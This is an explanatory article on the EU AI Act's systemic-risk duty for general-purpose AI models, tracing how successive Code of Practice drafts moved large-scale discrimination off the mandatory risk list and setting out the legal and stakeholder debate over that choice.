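# Should one systemic-risk duty for general-purpose AI models cover both societal harms and catastrophic hazards?

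## The EU's systemic-risk duty and the dispute over its scope

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it governs particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter governs general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also requires companies that provide the most advanced of these models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The legal definition of that term is broad enough to cover both a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and one that causes thousands of hiring tools to discriminate.

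Lawyers, researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether one systemic-risk duty should cover both societal harms and catastrophic hazards. Societal harms are harms to rights, equality, privacy or public discourse, usually spread over many people and many uses. Catastrophic hazards are possible sources of sudden or irreversible mass harm. They include large cyberattacks, loss of human control over an AI system, and weapons uplift, meaning help that lets someone make a weapon they could not otherwise make.

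### Which models carry the duty

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model is a component, which becomes an AI system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A bank's credit-scoring tool is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company. Much of the dispute depends on this distinction between model and system, because the systemic-risk duty falls on the provider of the model.

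Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The extra duty applies only to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into that class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. A machine performing a billion billion of these steps per second would take nearly four months to reach that figure.

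Providers can rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks. The Commission can reject the argument and can also change the threshold.

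Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a compute threshold can miss a smaller system deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while catching a large model that few people have integrated into other systems. The Commission can partly address this objection by designating models based on their impact, but only case by case.

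Once a model is in the class, its provider has four duties under Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives in full (the institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk):

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
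- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained full powers to enforce them, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

### What the law counts as a systemic risk

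The scope of the second duty depends on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines in one dense sentence.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a systemic risk must meet this definition. Both a moderate harm that is nearly certain and an enormous harm that is unlikely can therefore qualify.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(64), a model has those capabilities if it matches or exceeds the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the figure of 10^25 stays the same until the Commission amends it. Hacker and colleagues see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Lawyers also disagree about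 what "specific to" means.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects that are real or "reasonably foreseeable". Those effects can be on fundamental rights, on people's health or safety, on public security or on society in general. The wording does not rank fundamental rights above or below public security. The harm need not have happened already.

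Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build products on the model to the people who use those products. Bias fits this condition at least as well as weapons do, because a biased model can spread its bias to every product built on it, whereas a person seeking help with a pathogen needs only one point of access.

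The definition is also somewhat circular. A model falls in the systemic-risk class if it has frontier capabilities, and a risk is systemic if it is specific to frontier capabilities. To learn which dangers lawmakers had in mind, readers have to turn to Recital 110, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Recitals guide interpretation but create no obligations of their own.

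The European Commission's *Recital 110* page puts the two groups of harm in a single list. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities, failures of control and models that copy themselves. The same sentence also lists "harmful bias and discrimination", disinformation and harm to privacy "with threats to democratic values and human rights". An earlier sentence adds negative effects on democratic processes. The lawmakers who adopted the Act plainly considered both groups. They left open whether every item deserves the same treatment, because the recital neither ranks the harms nor sets out a procedure.

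The European Commission's own summaries have given different examples of systemic risk. In December 2024, its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) listed chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". Another version of the same answer cites the same recital but lists only weapons and loss of control.

Academic usage is closer to the longer list. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) screened 1,781 documents, kept 86 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories, which include control and warfare as well as discrimination, democracy and fundamental rights. They adopted the Act's definition and did not assess how plausible the risks were, so their review is evidence of how scholars use the term but not of which risks deserve priority.

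### What a code of practice does, and who wrote this one

The Act's requirement that providers "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives engineers little practical guidance, so the Act relies on codes of practice to supply the detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps providers and others to draw up a code, which should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out measures for managing them. Those measures must be proportionate and take account of the risks' severity and probability.

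Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard replaces it, and those who decline must show that they comply by other adequate means. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that for signatories it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code. Other providers should expect to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. The statute therefore still covers a risk that the code leaves out, but a signatory has much less reason to spend money on it.

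Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the legal news service Mondaq. Independent experts, 13 of them according to ActuIA's *AI Act*, wrote the text in successive drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs gave participants until 30 March 2025 to send written comments. Providers, civil society groups and academics could all argue for adding or removing a risk, but the chairs decided what went in, without a vote by participants.

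The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Code remains voluntary. The Commission once had the power to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union, but an amending law of July 2026 removed that power from Article 56(6) (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law did not change the definition of systemic risk or the four duties.

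### How the two kinds of harm differ

People who want to treat the two groups differently usually point to one of four contrasts.

The Act's definition of risk combines probability and severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent but less severe harm can look alike. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a given year and would harm a million people. Its expected toll is a thousand people a year, the same as that of a practice that harms a thousand people every year. But a regulator can count the victims of the practice, while it has to judge the event from laboratory tests and scenarios. Simple counting can also understate societal harms. Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk include collective harm that exceeds the sum of its individual parts, such as the failure of an institution that people no longer trust.

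Catastrophes are harder to reverse than many societal harms, which seems to favour putting them first, but the difference shrinks as societal harms grow in scale. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, whereas an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant and a court can award compensation. However, leaked personal data cannot be made private again, and few countries can easily rerun an election. Uuk and colleagues found enough writing on lasting damage to social structures and relationships to give "irreversible change" its own category, and concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually.

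Harms also differ in where they become visible. A laboratory can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but whether the same model discriminates in hiring depends on the employer's instructions, who applies, and how the employer uses the scores. According to Hacker and colleagues, critics of the Act have therefore complained that the duty attaches to models while many harms arise in systems and applications. Hacker and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which biased outputs from one leading model distort hiring, lending and content moderation together. Testers can look for that kind of bias in the model itself. Catastrophic hazards depend on context too. Recital 110 includes access to tools and release strategy among the factors that influence systemic risk.

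Finally, the two kinds of harm differ in who can prevent them. If a model will explain how to make a weapon, its provider is best placed to stop it, by training the model to refuse, restricting access or withholding release, and there may be nobody downstream who can intervene. For discrimination in hiring, the employer and the maker of the recruitment software can test results, set rules and keep a person in charge of decisions, and the Act has separate rules for such "high-risk" uses. But a small software firm cannot retrain the model it rents, so responsibility falls back on the provider when the fault lies in the model.

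Harmful manipulation shows that these contrasts do not cleanly separate societal harms from catastrophic hazards. Its effects are societal, since it influences what large numbers of people believe and do, and it can damage elections and public debate. The final Code nevertheless places it with CBRN, loss of control and cyber offence among the four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. There are reasons to group it with them, since researchers can measure in an experiment how persuasive a model is, and a provider can train it to refuse to run a deception campaign. But the harm still depends on someone spreading the messages, often through a platform that the model's provider does not own. Other rules also apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists harmful manipulation and deception first among the practices that the Act bans in AI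 systems, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to address risks to civic discourse.

### Dilution, crowding out and the possible designs

One claim in the dispute, the dilution claim, is that adding societal harms to a duty takes attention and resources from catastrophic hazards. The argument is that a provider has limited evaluators and time before a release, so a long list of risks makes it more likely to do a little about each.

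Others have the opposite worry, called crowding out. They say that a focus on catastrophe takes money, researchers and political interest away from harms already happening, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Lawmakers and code drafters have three broad designs to choose from.

One option is to have providers assess every systemic risk on a single list under the same requirements, whether it concerns nerve agents or bias. This is the most straightforward way to put Recital 110 into practice. Tests could differ, because Article 56 calls for measures in proportion to each risk, but providers would need a workable test and a standard for what is acceptable for every item on the list.

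A single duty can cover all systemic risks but set two levels of requirement. Every provider must fully assess some risks, but must fully assess others only if its own analysis identifies them. The final Code broadly takes this approach. Its effect depends on who sorts the risks into levels, and on whether a provider that finds no risks at the lower level has to justify that finding.

Under **separate regimes**, one law covers catastrophic hazards, and other laws on discrimination, data protection, platforms or particular uses cover societal harms. Each authority can then use methods and staff suited to its subject. But protection against societal harms then depends on how good those other laws are, and they may take effect late. For example, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the AI Act's high-risk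 rules on employment and essential services, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned.

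## How large-scale discrimination left the mandatory list

The drafters of the Code of Practice started with something close to a single list of systemic risks. Their first two drafts required every signatory to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, just as they did chemical weapons. In the third draft, published in March 2025, they moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers consider only under certain conditions, and they kept it off the mandatory list in the final Code. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk did not change during those months, but the drafters applied one part of it more strictly.

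### Discrimination in the four texts

The AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters defined discrimination in a single phrase, "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". They also counted bias among "dangerous model propensities", meaning harmful tendencies in a model's behaviour. Providers would have had to sort the propensities they identified into tiers of severity, with at least one tier for risk that would be intolerable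 without safeguards.

Other societal harms were optional from the start. Signatories "may identify" further systemic risks, and the drafters' examples included large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance. The drafters asked participants what should make a risk systemic and which risks to add to the main list, but not which to remove. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, replied that the drafters should broaden the entry on discrimination and called the qualifier "large-scale" unnecessary.

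The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five "selected systemic risks" but narrowed the entry, tracing the discrimination to "model propensities". Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and downstream products that inherit illegal patterns from the model. The entry excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse. It would therefore have covered recruitment software that rejected older applicants because of bias in the underlying model, but not an employer who deliberately told a model to reject them.

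The December draft required signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, although some summaries wrongly report that it was optional. Signatories committed to "treating the following as systemic risks", and discrimination was one of the five listed. A separate, weaker list covered other harms, such as privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which signatories only had to consider when they looked for additional risks. For each systemic risk they identified, signatories also had to define risk tiers, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable. A provider would therefore have had to write down what level of discrimination was unacceptable and justify that level.

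The drafters received 336 submissions on the December draft, according to the European Commission, and then cut the selected risks to four: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's March 2025 text lists "risk to non-discrimination" in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", next to freedom of expression and privacy. A signatory had to assess a risk from this appendix only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Neither condition applied to the four selected risks. Each signatory judged for itself whether both conditions were met, but had to assess the risk if it found that they were, so critics slightly overstate when they call the appendix optional.

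The March draft also required systemic risk tiers only for the four selected risks. Citing stakeholder feedback, the drafters explained that tiers might not be appropriate for other risks. A provider that chose to assess discrimination no longer had to define a measurable tier of unacceptable discrimination, though it still needed some criterion for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Discrimination was the only entry the drafters removed outright between December and March, but they also rewrote the entry on manipulation. In December, it covered election interference and "harmful distortions of public discourse". In March, it covered the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over several turns of conversation, with large-scale fraud and the manipulation of powerful decision-makers as examples. The drafters moved risks to democratic processes and risks from false content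 to the same appendix as discrimination. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list partly because they had narrowed it to something closer to what a tester can measure in a conversation with a model.

The March text still referred to discrimination. The entry on manipulation included the "exploitation of people based on protected characteristics", and "discriminatory bias" stayed on the list of model propensities that can give rise to systemic risk. A provider might therefore examine bias as a possible cause of another danger without assessing discrimination as a harm in itself.

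The drafters kept this structure in July 2025. An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out five broad types of risk that providers must use when they look for systemic risks. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five, but as Hacker and colleagues point out, the list of specified systemic risks does not include discrimination.

In the table below, "mandatory" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic. "Conditional" means that a signatory had to do so only if its own analysis concluded that it was.

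| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No separate entry |
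| Manipulation | Mandatory, with disinformation | Mandatory, with election interference | Mandatory, narrowed to distorting people's behaviour | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory, without intentional misuse | Conditional | Conditional |
| Privacy infringements | Optional example | Signatories must consider it | Conditional | Conditional |

### The reasons the drafters gave

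In December, the drafters published the considerations they had used to choose the five risks. Some came from the Act's definition, such as significant impact and being specific to high-impact capabilities. Three were practical: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, model providers should be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work should show that somebody can assess at least parts of it. The drafters accepted that providers might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it.

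By the drafters' own account, then, discrimination had qualified. They had not said that every risk must fully meet every consideration, so they may have judged discrimination strong on some and weak on others. It does well on the practical ones, since Recital 110 reports that international approaches have identified bias and discrimination as risks, and researchers have tested language models for bias for years.

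Discrimination fits less well with another group of considerations, about the nature of the harm: whether it arrives fast, compounds or cascades, is hard to reverse, and can come from a small group of actors or a few events. The release of a pathogen has all four features. Biased hiring tools can compound disadvantage, but they usually do so gradually and without a small group of attackers. The November draft had used the corresponding features only to describe risks, which could be "gradual" or "sudden" and could have a "low-impact high-probability" profile. When the drafters made high speed and asymmetric impact reasons for selecting a risk, they favoured catastrophic hazards even before they removed any risk from the mandatory list.

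In March, the drafters deleted the practical considerations, explaining that these might change and could depend on each signatory's situation. They kept the ones about the nature of the harm. In December, whether a risk was specific to advanced capabilities had been one consideration among several. It now became a condition that any risk outside the four mandatory ones had to meet. Discrimination fit this condition less well than it had fit the deleted considerations.

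The drafters gave two reasons in a short note beneath the four risks. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that some risks they had previously considered were serious, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They gave as examples the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online gatekeepers. They did not mention discrimination by name in the note.

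These reasons have different legal effects. If discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it falls outside the definition of systemic risk, and Article 55 requires nothing about it, regardless of how well other laws address it. If it is specific to them, Article 55 applies even where other laws cover the same harm. Recital 118 comes closest to an exemption, but it concerns only models built into the largest platforms and search engines. Hacker and colleagues explain that it presumes operators who manage risk under the Digital Services Act have met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Outside that case, the existence of other laws can justify saying less about discrimination in a code, but it cannot exempt a systemic risk from Article 55. It is also disputed whether those laws apply to a biased general-purpose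 model.

In a box in the December draft, the AI Office also noted that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, and suggested that the lists of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines. A voluntary code can set which risks signatories assess first, but it cannot change the meaning of "specific to" in the Act.

### Three readings of "specific to"

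A systemic risk must be "specific to" capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read this condition, and whether discrimination can qualify depends on which reading is used.

On the narrowest reading, the *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. That would exclude discrimination, because older and weaker models discriminate too. It would also exclude CBRN risk, since older models already carried some risk of helping a person who wanted a weapon, and cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns for the same reason. Lawmakers can hardly have intended a reading that excludes most of the risks in Recital 110, and the drafters cannot have relied on it, since they kept CBRN and cyber offence on the mandatory list.

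On another reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if its *level*, meaning its probability and severity taken together, is significantly higher for them than for less advanced models. CBRN risk qualifies if a frontier model gives a would-be attacker significantly more help than an older model does. Discrimination qualifies only if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe. A risk that is about equally high in old and new models does not qualify.

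On the widest reading, the risk only has to be specific to a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Producing text is such a capability. Discrimination qualifies easily, because a model that writes assessments of job applicants can discriminate through them. CBRN risk also qualifies, because a model gives instructions for a weapon by producing text.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the widest reading but conclude that the level reading prevails. The definition of risk supports the level reading because probability and severity are matters of degree. So does Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, under which systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". They cite Article 51 against the widest reading. It ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term included the ordinary ability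 to write text, since far smaller models share that ability. They add that the Code describes capabilities narrowly, with entries such as cyber offence and CBRN, and that the AI Office's guidelines exclude generic abilities from high-impact capabilities.

The argument from Article 51 is the strongest of these because it rests on the statute. The argument from the Code is nearly circular as evidence that the drafters read the Act correctly, because they wrote the narrow descriptions themselves. The AI Office's guidelines carry more weight than the Code because the Office enforces the duty, though a court could still disagree with them.

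CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that providers should not also have to link each risk to the model's comparative advantage over weaker models, because a model that crosses the threshold for systemic risk is already likely to have a high impact. This makes the duty simpler to apply, but it leaves the words "specific to" with very little effect. The Act uses those words to define which risks are systemic, and it has separate rules for which models are covered.

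The level reading does not by itself justify the drafters' decision, because it turns a legal question into a factual one whose answer depends on what a provider compares. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 3 in every 100 qualified applicants from a minority, and a frontier model wrongly rejects 2. The frontier model poses less risk per decision, but if employers use it for ten times as many decisions, it wrongly rejects nearly seven times as many people.

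The Act does not make clear which of these comparisons matters. Article 3(65) lists reach as one way a risk can have a significant impact on the market, but separately requires the risk to be specific to capabilities, which suggests that wide use alone is not enough. Recital 110 names capabilities and reach together, which suggests the opposite. Greater capabilities can also increase reach, because employers hand more decisions to a model when it becomes good enough to make them.

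### Whether bias grows with capability

The drafters' note contains no evidence that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. CDT responded that the two can be related, and cited research on prejudice against African-American English.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African-American English and in standard American English. Without mentioning the writer's race, they asked the models to describe the writer, match the writer with a job, and decide hypothetical criminal cases. The models described writers of African-American English more negatively, matched them with less prestigious jobs, and convicted them more often. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice, while their open statements about African Americans became more favourable.

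This result matters for the legal argument because a capability and a bias grew together, so a model that understands people better will not necessarily treat them more fairly. But the experiment used hypothetical decisions and models that are now several generations old. It shows that hidden bias can grow with model size, but not whether it has kept growing in the models the duty covers today.

In a review presented at a conference in June 2026, Hacker and colleagues call the findings on bias and model size mixed. Research at the AI company Anthropic found that larger models can show less of certain explicit biases after training with feedback from people or other models. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared many models and found that bias depended on the model and the context, and that greater size did not guarantee fairness. In another study in the review, implicit bias seemed to increase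 with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models.

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Explicit bias appears when someone asks a model directly whether one group is better than another, and developers can train models to avoid such answers. Implicit bias appears in a model's associations and choices when nobody has raised the subject. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test of unconscious attitudes for language models. They found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models that developers had trained to behave fairly. A provider that tested only for explicit bias could therefore report progress while its model still sorted applicants by stereotype.

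Model size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and from more efficient use of compute. Comparing small and large models of the same generation is weak evidence of how those methods affect bias. Evidence that fits the legal test would come from running the same hiring, lending or benefits tasks on successive models from one provider and reporting explicit and implicit bias separately.

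Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act. They rely less on rates of bias than on people using the most advanced models more widely, for more kinds of task and with more trust. They are comparing total harm rather than harm per decision, which is reasonable if wide use follows from capability. The argument is weaker where a model is widely used mainly because it is cheap or built into popular software, since a less capable model could then spread just as far.

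Discrimination must also have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues argue that it can, because biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital. They also argue that fundamental rights help to constitute the Union market, so large-scale violations affect the market even without a measurable economic loss. The economic argument is safer because it meets the requirement even if the wording is interpreted narrowly.

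Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are a useful comparison with discrimination. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4, and other work in which the rate fell as models grew larger. If the definition is read strictly in terms of the level of harm, hallucinations would stop being a systemic risk because newer models produce fewer of them, even though 29 per cent is still a high rate. The most advanced models might do more damage per error by making false claims sound more convincing, but Hacker and colleagues think this is at best a narrow basis for including hallucinations in the definition. The case for including discrimination is stronger, since at least some forms of bias appear to increase with model size.

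The evidence therefore does not show that discrimination is generally unrelated to capability, or that every advanced model discriminates more than its predecessors. Under the March draft, each provider had to resolve this uncertainty for its own model and document its selection of risks in its report to the AI Office. It did not have to compare old and new models, although doing so would have informed the choice.

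### Separating the definition from the choice of models

Hacker and colleagues trace these difficulties to a mistake in the Act. In their view, lawmakers merged the question of which risks are systemic with the question of which companies should have to manage them. A risk can be large, collective and able to spread through many products without coming from the most advanced model on the market. Their examples include image models well behind the frontier that have been used to make sexualised fake pictures of people, and old AI systems that fail repeatedly in banks.

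Under the current wording, how well a risk fits the definition also changes as newer models appear. A thousand recruitment tools might use the same biased frontier model. A year later, more capable models appear, and the old one no longer matches the most advanced. The tools still use it and reject the same applicants, but the definition now fits the risk less well. When progress slows and many models perform alike, it also becomes hard to say which ones are the "most advanced".

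Hacker and colleagues propose to define systemic risk by its significant effects and its ability to spread at scale, without the link to frontier capabilities or the condition about the Union market. The law would state separately which models the Article 55 duties apply to. Lawmakers could base this cut-off on a minimum amount of training compute, a benchmark score, a release date or the provider's size. They could justify it on practical grounds, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement on the likeliest sources of harm, without implying that other models are safe.

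This would change little for CBRN, because a provider above the threshold already has to assess that risk. For discrimination, the provider would ask whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination that spreads through other firms' products, and would no longer have to show that older models are significantly less harmful. It could use the mixed research on model size to judge how serious the risk is, but the duty would not depend on that research.

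The drawback of a wider definition is a longer list of risks. Hacker and colleagues would also count hallucinations and environmental damage as systemic, and a provider would have to consider every risk that met the definition, including risks that much weaker models also pose. Anyone who worries about dilution will see this as a reason to keep the words "specific to", since they are one of the few limits on how broad the duty is.

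The proposal requires new legislation, and even a new definition would not automatically return discrimination to the mandatory list. Because Article 56 calls for proportionate measures, drafters could still require every provider to fully assess some systemic risks while requiring less for others. They would have to justify that choice by severity, feasibility or the strength of other laws, and could no longer argue that discrimination falls outside the definition because older models also discriminate.

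## Objections to the narrow mandatory list

The third draft, published in March 2025, listed four mandatory risks. Rights groups, consumer advocates, the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act and the software company Hugging Face all objected to the list. Most wanted the drafters to add discrimination, privacy and other societal harms on the same terms as CBRN risks. Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable AI models, wanted an even shorter list.

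### Who wanted societal harms on the list

Eight of the objectors had negotiated the Act, seven for the European Parliament and one for Spain, which then held the Council presidency. The parliamentarians came from four political groups, from the Greens to the centre-right. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, that making it voluntary to address risks to rights "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the compromise that produced the Act. They asked her to reject the Code if necessary.

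Critics of the narrow list argued that once a model is in the systemic-risk class, whether for its capabilities or its reach, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses. In their view, the drafters had wrongly used the test for which models are covered to decide which risks must be assessed.

This argument is strongest for a model that the Commission designates because many people use it. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, whose reported training compute fell below the Act's threshold. The Commission could still designate R1, partly because of its number of users. Under the March draft, DeepSeek would then have had to assess discrimination only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, even if the Commission had designated R1 for its number of users.

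The Act's wording weakens Benifei and colleagues' objection. Their letter quotes the part of Article 3(65) that lists fundamental rights but omits "specific to the high-impact capabilities", a phrase in the same sentence that lawmakers had also agreed to. A court would start from the published text, which negotiators' recollections a year later cannot change. The letter and Recital 110 are good evidence that lawmakers expected the duty to cover some rights risks, but weaker evidence that every provider must assess each of those risks.

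The negotiators also cited case law under which only the legislature may set the essential rules of an EU law. The drafters had partly answered this in the preamble to the European Commission's March text, where signatories recognise that a measure's absence from the Code does not absolve them of responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Formally, the Code therefore did not reduce their duties under the Act, although the AI Office judges signatories mainly by the Code.

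Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected American pressure had contributed to the changes. The article contains no direct evidence that such pressure influenced the chairs. Benifei had just met the AI Office's experts and was optimistic that the drafters would reverse the changes. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, promised only to engage with all stakeholders, and in July the drafters kept discrimination off the mandatory list.

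Sixteen organisations and individuals made a similar demand in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen. They wanted the drafters to move fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images into the main list, but did not ask them to remove any catastrophic hazard. The signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, the free-expression group Article 19, and two think tanks that also work on the safety of advanced AI, The Future Society and Pour Demain.

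Other groups wrote separately:

- The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the list of risks and to weak transparency rules. In BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), it accepted that the Act limited what the Code could do, but said the drafters had ample room to protect consumers better.
- CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called optional status for rights risks "unacceptable" and contrary to Article 56(4). That provision concerns clear objectives and the interests of affected people, and does not list any risks, so it gives this objection little legal support. In its comments on the first draft, CAIDP had asked for a separate entry on "fundamental rights violations at scale".
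- WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video and technology, was more concerned about who decides. It argued that providers should not be the only ones choosing which risks to assess, and that assessments should examine how people are affected in real use as well as how a model performs in technical tests.

Several critics thought the drafters had copied what companies were already doing. In cep's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (2025), Küsters, a researcher at the think tank, said that the draft largely codified the practices of big American technology companies. *Civil society's urgent warning* examined the company safety frameworks that the chairs had cited and found only one that seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. It also expressed the fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies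 would sign.

That pressure did constrain the chairs, because providers could decline to sign. But that is a reason to make the requirements on discrimination workable, and it does not show that providers would have refused to sign a code that included them.

### Critics who thought the catastrophic hazards speculative

Most of these groups wanted a longer list but did not object to the four risks already on it. CDT Europe had also questioned some of those risks in its comments on the first draft, when discrimination was still mandatory. It called the drafters' priorities "backwards". It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the cyber or CBRN risk from existing technology, and it considered loss of control too vague to evaluate. It argued that because providers have limited capacity, work on these hazards could leave them less able to address harms supported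 by better evidence.

This argument applies the crowding-out claim within a single company. CDT Europe gave no example of a provider that had shifted resources in this way. It wanted the drafters to add privacy, mass surveillance and sexual abuse imagery, and either to rank the risks from least to most speculative or to say that their order was random. It did not ask them to delete the catastrophic hazards.

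CDT played down CBRN risk in its comments on the first draft because models might add little to what people could already do, but in March 2025 it objected when the drafters asked, in effect, how much advanced models add to discrimination. These positions are in some tension. Testing for added risk consistently would mean asking whether a recruitment model discriminates more than the human recruiters or older software it replaces. It may well do so, particularly if thousands of employers use the same model, but somebody would have to show that it does.

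CDT Europe also pointed out that a duty to mitigate can itself restrict rights. A company worried about biological weapons may block legitimate vaccine research. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and what counts as disinformation often depends on the reader's politics. CDT Europe therefore asked the drafters for narrower definitions. The drafters dropped disinformation from the mandatory list and narrowed the entry on manipulation. These changes went partly in the direction CDT Europe had suggested, but the parliamentary negotiators saw them as a loss for democracy.

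In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and mitigate, but suggested moving CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control to the appendix, at least until the next review in two years. It quoted a study that had found no immediate biological risk from current language models, and it described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It added that the research cited as evidence for loss of control came mainly from companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful.

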